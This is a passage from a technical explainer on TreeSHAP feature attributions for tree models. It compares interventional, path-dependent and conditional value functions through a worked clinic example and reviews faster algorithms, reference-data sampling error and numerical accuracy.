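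A leaf that neither row reaches can still contribute. For example, if the explained patient has only a fever and the reference patient has only a cough, both score 0. The hybrid with the explained patient's fever and the reference patient's cough reaches the leaf with a value of 80, where *U* is 1 and *V* is 2. Fever gets ½ × 80 = 40, and cough gets −40 because its absence kept the explained patient's score down. The two contributions sum to 0, which is the difference between the patients' scores.

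This cancellation happens at every leaf that takes some features from each row. The *U* positive shares add up to *U*!(*V* − *U*)!/*V*! times the leaf's value, and the *V* − *U* negative shares add up to minus the same amount. Only two leaves in each tree can affect the total. The explained row's leaf has *U* = *V* and adds its value, and the reference row's leaf has *U* = 0 and subtracts its value. If both rows end at the same leaf, *V* is 0, so the tree contributes nothing. The total for the pair is therefore *F*(*x*) − *F*(*z*).

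### The clinic patient against 100 reference patients

We can now explain the score of 80 for the patient with both symptoms, using all 100 training patients as references. References with the same symptoms give the same result, so four walks are enough.

| Reference patients | Number | Symptoms that part the rows | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 40 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 10 | Cough | 0 | 80 |
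| Cough only | 10 | Fever | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | Both | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 100 | | 24 | 24 |

For a reference patient with only a cough, the two rows take different branches at the fever split. On the explained patient's side, both rows take the same branch at the cough split because both patients cough. The walk reaches the leaf of value 80 with *U* = *V* = 1, so fever gets the full 80 points.

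The averages add up to 48, the same total that path-dependent TreeSHAP divides into 36 for fever and 12 for cough. Interventional TreeSHAP splits the total equally because the model treats the two symptoms identically and the training data has as many patients with only a fever as with only a cough.

### What the walk costs

At each leaf, all the features from *x* get the same positive amount and all the features from *z* get the same negative amount, so Algorithm 3 computes two numbers there instead of looping over the features. The leaf returns both numbers to the split above, which sums its children's positive and negative amounts separately and passes the two sums up the tree. When *x* and *z* go to different children of a split, the split's feature receives the positive total from the child that *x* enters plus the negative total from the child that *z* enters.

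For a reference patient with neither symptom, the leaf with value 80 returns 40 and 0. The cough split credits cough with 40 and passes the 40 up to the fever split, which credits fever with 40.

With the factorials stored in a lookup table, the work at each node is constant. A tree with *L* leaves has fewer than 2*L* nodes, so *T* trees and *R* reference rows take O(*TRL*) steps for each explained prediction. The path-dependent version takes O(*TLD*²) steps for trees of depth *D*, so the interventional bound has *R* in place of *D*². With 200 reference rows, the interventional bound is twice as large at depth ten and 12.5 times as large at depth four. Both bounds are worst cases, and a walk takes far fewer steps when the explained row and the reference row follow the same branch near the root, because it then skips the other branch. Newer algorithms need less computation for large reference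 sets.

Lundberg and colleagues also use Algorithm 3 to explain probabilities instead of margins, because a comparison with one reference row still works after margins are converted to probabilities. Suppose a patient has a margin of 0 (a probability of 50%), a reference patient has a margin of −4 (1.8%), and one feature accounts for 1 of the 4 points between them. The feature then gets a quarter of the 48.2-point gap in probability, or about 12 percentage points. The algorithm rescales the attributions this way for each reference row before averaging. The averages add up to the gap in probability, but their division among the features is an approximation, because the algorithm never converts the hybrids' margins to probabilities. The same rescaling can explain a model's error. In the SHAP library, the options for explaining a probability or a log loss work only with the interventional version.

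### Which rows to choose

The reference data determines which patients the attributions compare this patient with. Fever and cough get 24 points each when the reference data is all 100 training patients, and 40 each when it is only the 40 patients with no symptoms. When it is only the 10 patients with a fever and no cough, cough gets all 80 points and fever gets none, which is the right answer if the clinic wants to know why this patient scores higher than other patients with a fever.

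For the same reason, attributions from different months are comparable only if the reference data stay the same. Suppose the clinic updates its reference data to match the flu season, when 60 of every 100 patients have both symptoms and 20 have neither. Each symptom's attribution falls from 24 to 16, although the patient and the model have not changed.

A single average row can't generally replace a set of reference rows, because a tree's output for the average row is generally not its average output. The clinic's average patient has a value of one half for both fever and cough. If the tree treats one half as "no", this patient scores 0 and each symptom gets 40 points. If the tree treats it as "yes", the patient scores 80 and each symptom gets 0 points. Neither score matches the average output of 32. Lundberg and colleagues used the mean of their kidney data as a single reference when they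 compared the accuracy of different estimation methods, which works because every method in that test estimates the same quantity.

When a category such as blood group is stored as several yes/no columns, a hybrid can take some of those columns from each row and end up with two blood groups or none. Laberge and Pequignot extended the algorithm to treat such a set of columns as one feature, which the SHAP library did not support at the time.

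The reference data for a comparison with the whole population is usually a random sample of the training data. According to the documentation of Alibi, another Python library for explaining models, a couple of hundred rows give enough accuracy as long as they cover the full range of the data. A random sample of that size may miss a rare group of patients.

### How many rows to choose

Lundberg and colleagues used 200 reference rows in their experiments. SHAP's current documentation calls 100 to 1,000 random rows a good size and notes that running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the library has used the interventional version when the user passes reference data and the path-dependent version otherwise, so supplying a dataset also changes the value function.

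The library may also use fewer rows than the user supplies, because SHAP's Independent masker, which handles reference data, keeps at most 100 rows by default and takes a random subsample of anything larger. The maintainer CloseChoice (2024) proposed a warning about this in *improve transparency concerning background samples*. A user replied that the tree explainer cut the reference data to 100 rows no matter what they tried, and CloseChoice answered that it should not. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52 logs a message when it subsamples reference data, but at a level that Python does not display by default. A user can check how many rows were kept by counting those in the explainer's data attribute.

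The number of reference rows matters because interventional values are exact only for the reference set used. Algorithm 3 has no random error for a given set, but a different random sample from the same population gives different attributions. The documentation of the R function *permshap*, which computes Shapley values for any type of model, similarly describes its results for small numbers of features as "exact with respect to the selected background data".

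*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom et al., 2023) shows that the mean squared error of such estimates is typically inversely proportional to the number of reference rows. Halving the root mean squared error therefore takes four times as many rows and four times as much computation.

The clinic example shows the size of the effect. Each reference patient gives cough an attribution of 0, 40 or 80, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 26.5. If the clinic draws its references at random from a large population with the same mix of symptoms, the standard error of cough's attribution is 26.5/√*R*:

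| Reference rows | Standard error | As a share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 11% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 3% |

An error of this size can reverse the order of two similar features. If a sample of 100 contains 13 patients with only a cough and 7 with only a fever, fever's attribution exceeds cough's by 80 × 6/100 = 4.8 points for every patient with both symptoms, although the two attributions are equal in the population. Averaging over more of these patients does not remove the error, because the library compares them all with the same references.

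Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this instability on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network on 70% of the admissions to predict whether a patient would die. They then drew 100 random reference sets from this training data at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows. They used each set to compute attributions for the remaining 13,476 admissions and compared the results.

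The variance of the attributions fell for all 21 variables as the number of reference rows increased. Between 100 and 1,000 rows, it fell 14-fold for age, 11-fold for systolic blood pressure and 5-fold for heart rate. The median fall was 13-fold, a little more than the tenfold fall expected if variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows.

The researchers also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution and compared the rankings from different reference sets using two scores, each from 0 to 1. One measures how far each quarter of the ranking contains the same variables, and the other measures how often neighbouring variables keep the same order.

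| Reference rows | Same variables in each quarter | Same order of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Even 100 rows were enough to place most variables in the right quarter of the ranking, but 1,000 rows were not enough to determine the exact order. The order was more stable for the most and least important variables than for those in the middle. With 100 rows, the score for neighbouring variables was 0.48 in the most important quarter and 0.62 in the least important, compared with 0.27 and 0.36 in the two middle quarters.

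These figures come from one hospital dataset and one neural network, explained with a method for neural networks, so the exact scores may differ for boosted trees. The underlying cause still applies, because Algorithm 3 also averages over a random sample of rows. Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest reference set that computing resources allow. Running time is proportional to the number of rows, so a trial with 100 rows is enough to predict how long a larger set will take. They also relay suggestions for making the set more representative, either by sampling from dense regions of the data or by clustering the rows.

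The exact order of the features matters most when someone acts on the top features of a single prediction. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and Filom and colleagues describe attributions as one way to identify the largest factor. A lender can test whether the stated reasons depend on the reference sample by recomputing the attributions with several independently drawn reference sets.

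## Faster algorithms and numerical accuracy

A system that monitors attributions has to explain every prediction, or at least a large sample. Lundberg and colleagues reported 0.08 seconds per prediction for a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten, and at that speed a million predictions a day would take 22 hours of computing. Interventional TreeSHAP is slower still when the reference set is large, because it walks the trees separately for every pairing of an explained row with a reference row. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) estimated that, for a model of 100 trees of depth six, the SHAP library's algorithm would need eight years to explain 3 million network connection records against 5 million reference rows, or about 15 trillion pairs.

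### Storing and parallelising repeated work

The path-dependent algorithm repeats a lot of work from patient to patient. At a given leaf, only the one fractions differ between patients, and each is 0 or 1. A path with *D* features therefore has at most 2^*D* different results, or four for the clinic's leaf with a value of 80. Version 2 of Yang's Fast TreeSHAP computes them all in advance and looks up the right one for each patient. Version 1 needs no extra memory but reduces the running time only by a constant factor.

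Version 2 stores up to 64 results per leaf at depth six and up to 262,144 at depth 18. In *Linear TreeShap*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested it on two datasets with trees of depth 2 to 18. On one dataset, version 2 needed so much memory at depth 18 that it fell back to version 1.

GPUTreeSHAP does the same amount of arithmetic as the original algorithm but runs it in parallel on a graphics processor. It treats each path from root to leaf as a separate job and groups paths of similar length so that little of the processor is idle. On the 3 million network records, the SHAP library took 51 minutes to compute path-dependent attributions, Fast TreeSHAP took 373 seconds and GPUTreeSHAP took 7.9 seconds.

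### Counting subsets with polynomials

Linear TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, reduces the arithmetic itself. It stores the original algorithm's running totals, one for each set size, in a polynomial. For the clinic's leaf with a value of 80 and a patient with both symptoms, each feature on the path contributes a factor *z* + *oy*:

$$(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y^2$$

The coefficient of *yᵏ* is the total for sets of size *k*. Multiplying by a factor corresponds to EXTEND, and dividing by a factor to UNWIND. Dividing by fever's factor leaves 0.8 + *y*. Weighting each coefficient by one half and adding the results gives 0.9, the value of *w* for fever found earlier.

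Linear TreeSHAP adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split, then removes the split's feature once from the sum, instead of removing every feature separately at every leaf. Leaves at different depths have polynomials of different degrees, so it multiplies the lower-degree ones by 1 + *y* until the degrees match. This is the factor for a feature that makes no difference (*z* = *o* = 1), so it doesn't change the Shapley values. The time for one tree falls from O(*LD*²) to O(*LD*).

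### The integral form on a two-feature path

Three papers from 2026 replace the sum over set sizes with an integral. To see why this works, give every feature on a path a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and learn the features in the order in which they arrive. All orders are equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature *i* arrives at time *t*, each other feature has already arrived with probability *t*, independently of the rest. Its average factor is therefore (1 − *t*)*z* + *to*. Multiplying these factors and averaging over *t* gives the contribution of a leaf with value *u*:

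$$\phi_i = (o_i - z_i)\,u \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \bigl[(1-t)\,z_j + t\,o_j\bigr]\,dt$$

For the clinic patient with both symptoms, only one other feature is on the path each time:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = 0.5 \times 80 \int_0^1 (0.8 + 0.2t)\,dt = 40 \times 0.9 = 36$$

$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = 0.2 \times 80 \int_0^1 (0.5 + 0.5t)\,dt = 16 \times 0.75 = 12$$

A computer can calculate this integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method that evaluates the function at a few fixed values of *t* and takes a weighted average. With *n* points, it gives the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2*n* − 1. A path with *d* distinct features produces a polynomial of degree *d* − 1, so *d*/2 points, rounded up, are enough. The clinic's path needs one point, *t* = 0.5, where the two functions equal 0.9 and 0.75. A path with three features needs two points. If the other two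 features both have *z* = 0.5 and *o* = 1, the function is (0.5 + 0.5*t*)². At *t* = 0.211 and *t* = 0.789 it equals 0.367 and 0.800, which average 0.583, the same result as the calculation by set sizes.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives the same calculation from gradients. Suppose we know a patient's fever status with probability *p* and cough status with probability *q*. The patient's expected score is then 80(0.5 + 0.5*p*)(0.8 + 0.2*q*). At *p* = *q* = 0.5, its slope is 36 in *p* and 12 in *q*. On longer paths, the Shapley value is a weighted average of such slopes at several probabilities, each shared by all features. At each probability, one walk over a tree gives the slopes for all features in O(*L*) time, so the whole calculation, called TreeGrad-Shap, takes O(*LD*).

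The paper's main proposal is a different score for ranking features. To compute it, the method searches for the set of features that raises the prediction most when known and lowers it most when unknown, and averages the slopes found during the search. Unlike SHAP values, the resulting scores don't satisfy linearity and may not add up to the prediction.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) always use eight quadrature points in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, however deep the tree. Eight points are exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features, and only two of their 12 test models had paths with more. For those two, they found that the error from using too few points was smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit output. A fixed number of points also suits processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. On the 12 models, the method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as XGBoost's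 existing TreeSHAP on a CPU (median 3.8), and 1.8 to 7 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP on a GPU.

### Trees and reference data as Boolean formulas

Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF algorithm handles both versions of TreeSHAP. For each split on the path to a leaf, it records whether a row's value takes the path's branch. Combining the records of an explained row and a reference row gives a Boolean formula for when a hybrid of the two reaches the leaf. If the explained patient has both symptoms and the reference patient has neither, the formula for the leaf with a value of 80 is "fever known and cough known". If the reference patient has only a cough, the formula is "fever known".

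Reference rows with the same record give the same formula, so WOODELF only has to count how common each record is. For the clinic patient with both symptoms:

| Reference patient | Share in the data | Share from cover | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 80 | 0 |
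| Neither | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 40 | 40 |

Weighting the last two columns by the shares in the data gives the interventional attributions, 24 points each. Weighting them by the shares from cover gives the path-dependent attributions, 36 and 12 points. The same program computes both, with only the shares changed.

WOODELF computes such a total in advance for every record that an explained row could have. To explain a row, it then looks up one entry per feature at each leaf and adds the entries. The running time grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of reference rows, rather than their product. An earlier algorithm, PLTreeSHAP, scales the same way, but it took 44 minutes to explain the 3 million network records against 5 million reference rows with 127 features. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. Reference sets of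 this size nearly eliminate the sampling error. In the clinic example, the standard error of cough's attribution would be about 0.01 points.

Both algorithms scale poorly with tree depth. For each feature on a path, only the explained row passes, only the reference row passes, or both do. (If neither passes, no hybrid reaches the leaf.) This makes 3^*D* combinations at depth *D*, which is 729 at depth six and 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the number to 2^*D*. When both rows pass, hybrids reach the leaf whether or not the feature is known, so the algorithm gets the attributions for this case by adding those for "known" and "unknown".

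In a test that explained 118,108 card transactions against 472,432 reference rows, WOODELF-HD took 104 seconds at tree depth 12, while WOODELF took 58 minutes. Above depth 15, WOODELF and PLTreeSHAP ran out of memory on a machine with 50 GB. WOODELF-HD finished at depth 21 in three hours, or 12 minutes with a graphics processor. It is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid both computation proportional to the product of the two row counts and exponential growth with depth.

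### Complexity and timings compared

In the table, *n* is the number of explained rows, *R* the number of reference rows, *T* the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. Timings marked "network" are for the 3 million network records, with 5 million reference rows for the interventional version.

| Algorithm | Version | Running time grows with | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|
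| Original TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | *nTLD*² | Network: 51 min |
| Original TreeSHAP | Interventional | *nRTL* | Network: 8 years (estimate) |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2 | Path-dependent | *nTLD* + *TLD* 2^*D* | Network: 373 s |
| GPUTreeSHAP | Path-dependent | *nTLD*² | Network: 7.9 s |
| Linear TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | *nTLD* | Fastest method in its own tests at depths 2–18 |
| TreeGrad-Shap | Path-dependent | *nTLD* | 104 s for 10 images in Python, against 46 s for Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
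| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | *nTL* | 5.6 s for 1,000 images and 10,000 trees, against 51.8 s for TreeSHAP |
| PLTreeSHAP | Interventional | *RTL* + *nTD* 3^*D* | Network: 44 min |
| WOODELF | Path-dependent | *nTLD* + *TLD* 3^*D* | Network: 96 s, or 3.3 s on a graphics processor |
| WOODELF | Interventional | *RTL* + *nTLD* + *TLD* 3^*D* | Network: 162 s, or 16 s on a graphics processor |
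| WOODELF-HD | Interventional | *RTL* + *nTLD* + *TLD*² 2^*D* | Transactions at depth 12: 104 s |

Most of these timings come from the inventors of one of the algorithms compared, and they mostly cover the conditions that algorithm was built for. WOODELF's preparation takes the same time for ten rows as for ten million, so Nadel and Wettenstein expect older methods to be faster on small datasets or very deep trees. The best method for a nightly batch may therefore be a poor choice for explaining single predictions as they arrive.

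### Rounding error and what "exact" means

Without rounding, all these algorithms would return the exact Shapley values of their value function, except Quadrature-TreeSHAP on paths with more than 16 features. But processors round after every operation, to about seven significant digits for 32-bit numbers and about 16 for 64-bit numbers. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) call a result ε-exact if no feature's attribution is off by more than ε in exact arithmetic. They state that this guarantee covers neither rounding nor the error from using a limited reference set.

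Rounding usually matters little in practice. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for an XGBoost model that detects network intrusions, the attributions for 50 rows added up to the margin within 0.0000043. This is a weak test, though, because an error that moves credit from one feature to another doesn't change the total.

The original algorithm can lose accuracy on deep trees because UNWIND recovers old weights by subtraction, as in the clinic's 0.217 − 0.083 = 0.133. Subtracting two rounded numbers that are nearly equal cancels their leading digits, so rounding errors make up a larger part of the result. UNWIND then uses that result to compute the next weight. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu trained models of increasing depth on images of clothing and measured how far the attributions were from adding up. The original algorithm became unstable beyond depth 32, while the integral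 form stayed accurate. Within a leaf, the integral form avoids cancellation because it only multiplies and adds positive numbers.

Linear TreeSHAP has a more serious problem. To save time, it stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, then converts these to Shapley values using the inverse of a matrix of powers of those points. Li and colleagues found that this matrix could magnify small errors more than 100,000-fold at depth 20, and the factor grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to 10¹⁵ times that of TreeGrad-Shap, large enough to leave almost no correct digits in 64-bit arithmetic. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that TreeGrad-Shap, Quadrature-TreeSHAP and their own method evaluate the same polynomials at the same kind of points, so all three share the better accuracy.

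How much this affects a user depends on how the trees grow. XGBoost limits depth to six by default, far below the point where the original algorithm fails. LightGBM sets no depth limit by default and extends the most useful branch first, which can produce deep, narrow trees. When Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu grew trees of up to 512 leaves this way, the maximum depth ranged from 20 to 52, depending on the dataset.

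### What the main libraries run

XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP to replace their existing TreeSHAP code. As of May 2026, it was expected in the release after 3.2.0, and the GPU version was still in progress. Users call the same pred_contribs option. The SHAP library uses XGBoost's own code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so it gets the faster method when XGBoost is upgraded to a version that includes it.

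To compute interventional values, the SHAP library still pairs every explained row with every reference row. WOODELF is available as a separate Python package, which now uses WOODELF-HD by default.

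## Why the two versions give different answers

For the clinic patient with both symptoms, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever 36 points and cough 12, while interventional TreeSHAP gives each 24. Both results are exact, but the two methods use different value functions *v(S)*.

A third value function is the conditional expectation, the average prediction among rows that share the known feature values. Its Shapley values are called conditional, observational or on-manifold, and interventional values are also called marginal or off-manifold. When features are independent, all three functions give the same values apart from sampling error. In the clinic, the functions differ because fever and cough are correlated.

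### The clinic tree with cough first

The clinic's tree splits on fever first, but a tree that splits on cough first can give each patient the same score as the clinic's tree. It gives the 50 patients without a cough a score of 0. It then splits the 50 with a cough on fever, giving 80 to the 40 who have a fever and 0 to the 10 who don't. Ten patients have only a fever and ten have only a cough, so both first splits reduce the error by the same amount, and training doesn't favor either tree.

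The table compares the two trees, with all scores in points. *v*(fever) and *v*(cough) are the expected scores when we know only that the named symptom is present.

| Method | *v*(fever) | *v*(cough) | Patient with both symptoms | Patient with fever only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever first | 64 | 40 | Fever 36, cough 12 | Fever 16, cough −48 |
| Path-dependent, cough first | 40 | 64 | Fever 12, cough 36 | Fever 4, cough −36 |
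| Interventional, either tree | 40 | 40 | Fever 24, cough 24 | Fever 4, cough −36 |
| Conditional, either tree | 64 | 64 | Fever 24, cough 24 | Fever 16, cough −48 |

For the patient with both symptoms, the two symptoms swap path-dependent values between the trees, although the training data and the score are the same. The recursion computes the correct conditional expectation for the feature at the root, because the cover below that split counts only patients who share the patient's value for that feature. The root feature therefore gets its conditional value, while the other feature gets its interventional value of 40, as cough did in the original tree.

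The interventional and conditional attributions agree for the patient with both symptoms only because the example is symmetrical, which makes *v*(fever) and *v*(cough) equal under each method. They disagree for the patient with only a fever. Knowing that this patient has no cough gives an expected score of 0 under every method, but knowing about the fever gives 40 under the interventional method and 64 under the conditional one. The interventional attribution of fever is therefore ½(40 − 32) + ½(0 − 0) = 4, and the conditional one is ½(64 − 32) + ½(0 − 0) = 16. In each case, the attributions of fever and cough add up to −32. For this patient, the path-dependent values equal the conditional ones if the tree splits on fever first and the interventional ones if it splits on cough first.

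### The same function from different trees

Filom and colleagues, in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, describe this fault as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Their example has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each ranging from −1 to 1. The model returns 2.03 if *x*₂ is negative. If *x*₂ is positive, it returns 1 when *x*₁ is negative and 2 when *x*₁ is positive. Two different trees compute this model, one splitting on *x*₂ first and the other on *x*₁ first.

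They chose the data so that training could easily produce either tree. The variance left after the first split is 0.160 for one and 0.158 for the other. The average prediction is 1.74, and 27% of rows get a prediction of 1. For those rows, the attributions work out as follows:

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, *x*₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, *x*₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
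| Interventional, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

If a lender used path-dependent values to give the main reason for a low score, the feature it named would depend on which tree happened to come out of training.

More data does not remove the problem. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that path-dependent values can stay a fixed distance from the interventional values however many rows go into the cover counts. In simulations with two features that had a correlation of 0.3, they trained XGBoost models on 500 or 5,000 rows and measured the error against each model's true interventional values. With more rows, the path-dependent error did not shrink, but the error of FastPD, their algorithm for computing the interventional *v(S)* from reference rows, fell substantially.

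Liu and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 96 benchmark datasets. They split each XGBoost model into main effects and interactions, and measured the importance of each part twice, once using cover and once using all the reference data. The two measurements differed by more than 30% on 33 datasets. FastPD with 100 reference rows differed from its full-data result by that much on nine datasets. So the cover-based shortcut was often adequate, but a small reference sample was usually better.

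The choice can change an interpretation. In one of their examples, a model predicts income from US census data. FastPD estimated that the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age, and had no effect or a slightly negative one for wives of the same age. The cover-based method showed no effect for either.

### What path-dependent values estimate

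In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues described each leaf's weight in the recursion as the proportion of training rows matching the known features that fall into that leaf, which would make the method conditional. Other researchers accepted that description, including Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, whose 2020 paper *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* listed this version of TreeSHAP alongside methods that explicitly model the dependence between features.

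The description is wrong because path-dependent TreeSHAP weights a split on an unknown feature using only the earlier splits and ignores the known features. The probability of reaching a leaf is a product of branch probabilities, and each of these should depend on both. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) calls this the path dependency issue.

Liu and colleagues trace the recursion to before SHAP, when Jerome Friedman used the same weighting by cover in 2001 to approximate partial dependence functions. A partial dependence function fixes some features and averages the model's output over the others, so it is the interventional *v(S)*. Researchers have used one calculation to approximate two different quantities, and with correlated features it does not reliably give either.

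Later work is more careful. The 2022 review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* still groups path-dependent TreeSHAP with the conditional methods, but marks it as biased and the interventional version as unbiased. Filom and colleagues call the approximation imperfect and treat the cover-based *v(S)* as a separate value function that depends on the tree. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated. That is true of the methods in general, but single predictions can be exceptions, such as the one for the fever-only patient under the cough-first tree.

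### The argument for interventional values

The dispute over which value function TreeSHAP should use is separate from the fault in the recursion, because even an exact algorithm for conditional values would give different answers from interventional TreeSHAP.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an attribution should describe what happens when someone sets a model input to a certain value. Observing a cough makes a fever more likely, but typing "cough" into the model's input leaves the temperature field unchanged. The average over unknown inputs should therefore use their ordinary distribution, whatever the known inputs are, which gives the interventional *v(S)*. The argument requires no knowledge of how the symptoms cause each other, because it concerns the model's inputs and output.

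They support it with a model that returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, applied to data in which the two features are always equal. Conditional values divide the credit equally between the features, although changing *x*₂ would never change the output. We can see the same effect in the clinic by adding a column for whether the patient feels hot. Suppose the answer always matches the fever column and the tree never uses it. For the patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

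| Method | Fever | Feels hot | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Conditional | 13.3 | 13.3 | 21.3 |

Learning that the patient feels hot raises the conditional expectation from 32 to 64, just as learning about the fever does, so the feels-hot column gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. This is consistent with the Shapley properties, because missingness only covers features that never change *v*, and this one does. Janzing and colleagues point out that people usually want an input to get no credit if it cannot affect the model's output. Interventional values guarantee this, and path-dependent values do too, because the trees never split on unused features.

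The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index substantial credit because it correlates with the features the model uses. An engineer looking for the cause of a bad prediction could therefore waste time investigating a column the model doesn't use.

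### The argument for conditional values

Interventional values require the model's output for combinations of feature values that may not exist. In the clinic with the extra column, some hybrids have a fever but do not feel hot, a combination no patient has. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two, where replacing the third feature alone almost always breaks that relation. A tree still sends such a row to a leaf and returns its value, but the training data cannot be used to judge whether that value is sensible.

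These impossible rows can determine the explanation. Suppose the clinic retrains its model and the new tree splits on "feels hot" instead of fever. Every real patient gets the same score as before, but the interventional values move all 24 of fever's points to "feels hot", while the conditional values remain 13.3, 13.3 and 21.3. Supporters of conditional values consider their result better because the two models differ only on impossible rows.

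The same weakness can be used to hide discrimination. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones. As a result, Shapley values computed from hybrids give that feature no credit. Conditional values cannot be manipulated in this way because they depend only on the model's predictions for realistic inputs.

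Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. A lender may remove race from its model but keep a postcode that strongly predicts it. Interventional values for race are then zero by definition, whereas conditional values can show that the model's predictions carry information about race. Chen and colleagues agree that this helps detect bias, but note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find proxy variables too.

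### Objections to both, and replies

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values rely on impossible hybrids and conditional values depend on which redundant features the analyst includes. In the clinic example, conditional values give fever and cough 24 points each without the "feels hot" column. With it, fever and "feels hot" together get 26.7 and cough gets 21.3, although neither the model nor any patient has changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they count a duplicate of it as a separate feature.

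Kumar and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to both value functions. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. If the values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one value is much further from its average than the other. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected prediction at zero, so the Shapley formula always divides a product like this equally. They conclude that Shapley values are not a suitable general measure of feature importance.

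Chen and colleagues reply that interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", so each value function suits a different purpose. In the first of two experiments testing this, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test's design largely guaranteed this result, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting the feature.

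In the second experiment, they took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep only one or a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But a linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

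*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes two cases with identical mathematics that call for different explanations. In both, a model uses feature *x*₁ and ignores a correlated feature *x*₂. In a court, *x*₁ is a previous offence and *x*₂ is race, and the defendant needs to know that the model does not use race. In a hospital, *x*₁ is a high heart rate and *x*₂ is obesity, and the patient benefits from learning that losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk. The hospital explanation holds only if obesity affects heart rate, which a correlation cannot establish.

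They also reject the label "true to the data" for conditional values, because these values describe the model and the data together. They instead divide each conditional value into a part from setting the feature and a part from what the feature reveals about the others. For the patient with only a fever, the conditional value for fever is 16. If we learn about the fever first, the expected score rises from 32 to 64. Setting fever alone accounts for 8 of those points (32 to 40), and the higher chance of a cough accounts for the other 24 (40 to 64). If we learn about the fever after the absence of a cough, the score doesn't change. Averaged over the two orders, 4 of the 16 points come from fever itself and 12 from its association with cough.

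ManifoldShap, by Taufiq and colleagues, is a compromise between the two versions. It fills in unknown features as the interventional version does but discards hybrids outside the range of realistic data. This prevents manipulation through impossible rows, but features the model doesn't use can still get credit. In the clinic with the extra column, discarding every hybrid whose fever and "feels hot" entries disagree gives 13.3, 13.3 and 21.3 points, the same as the conditional version.

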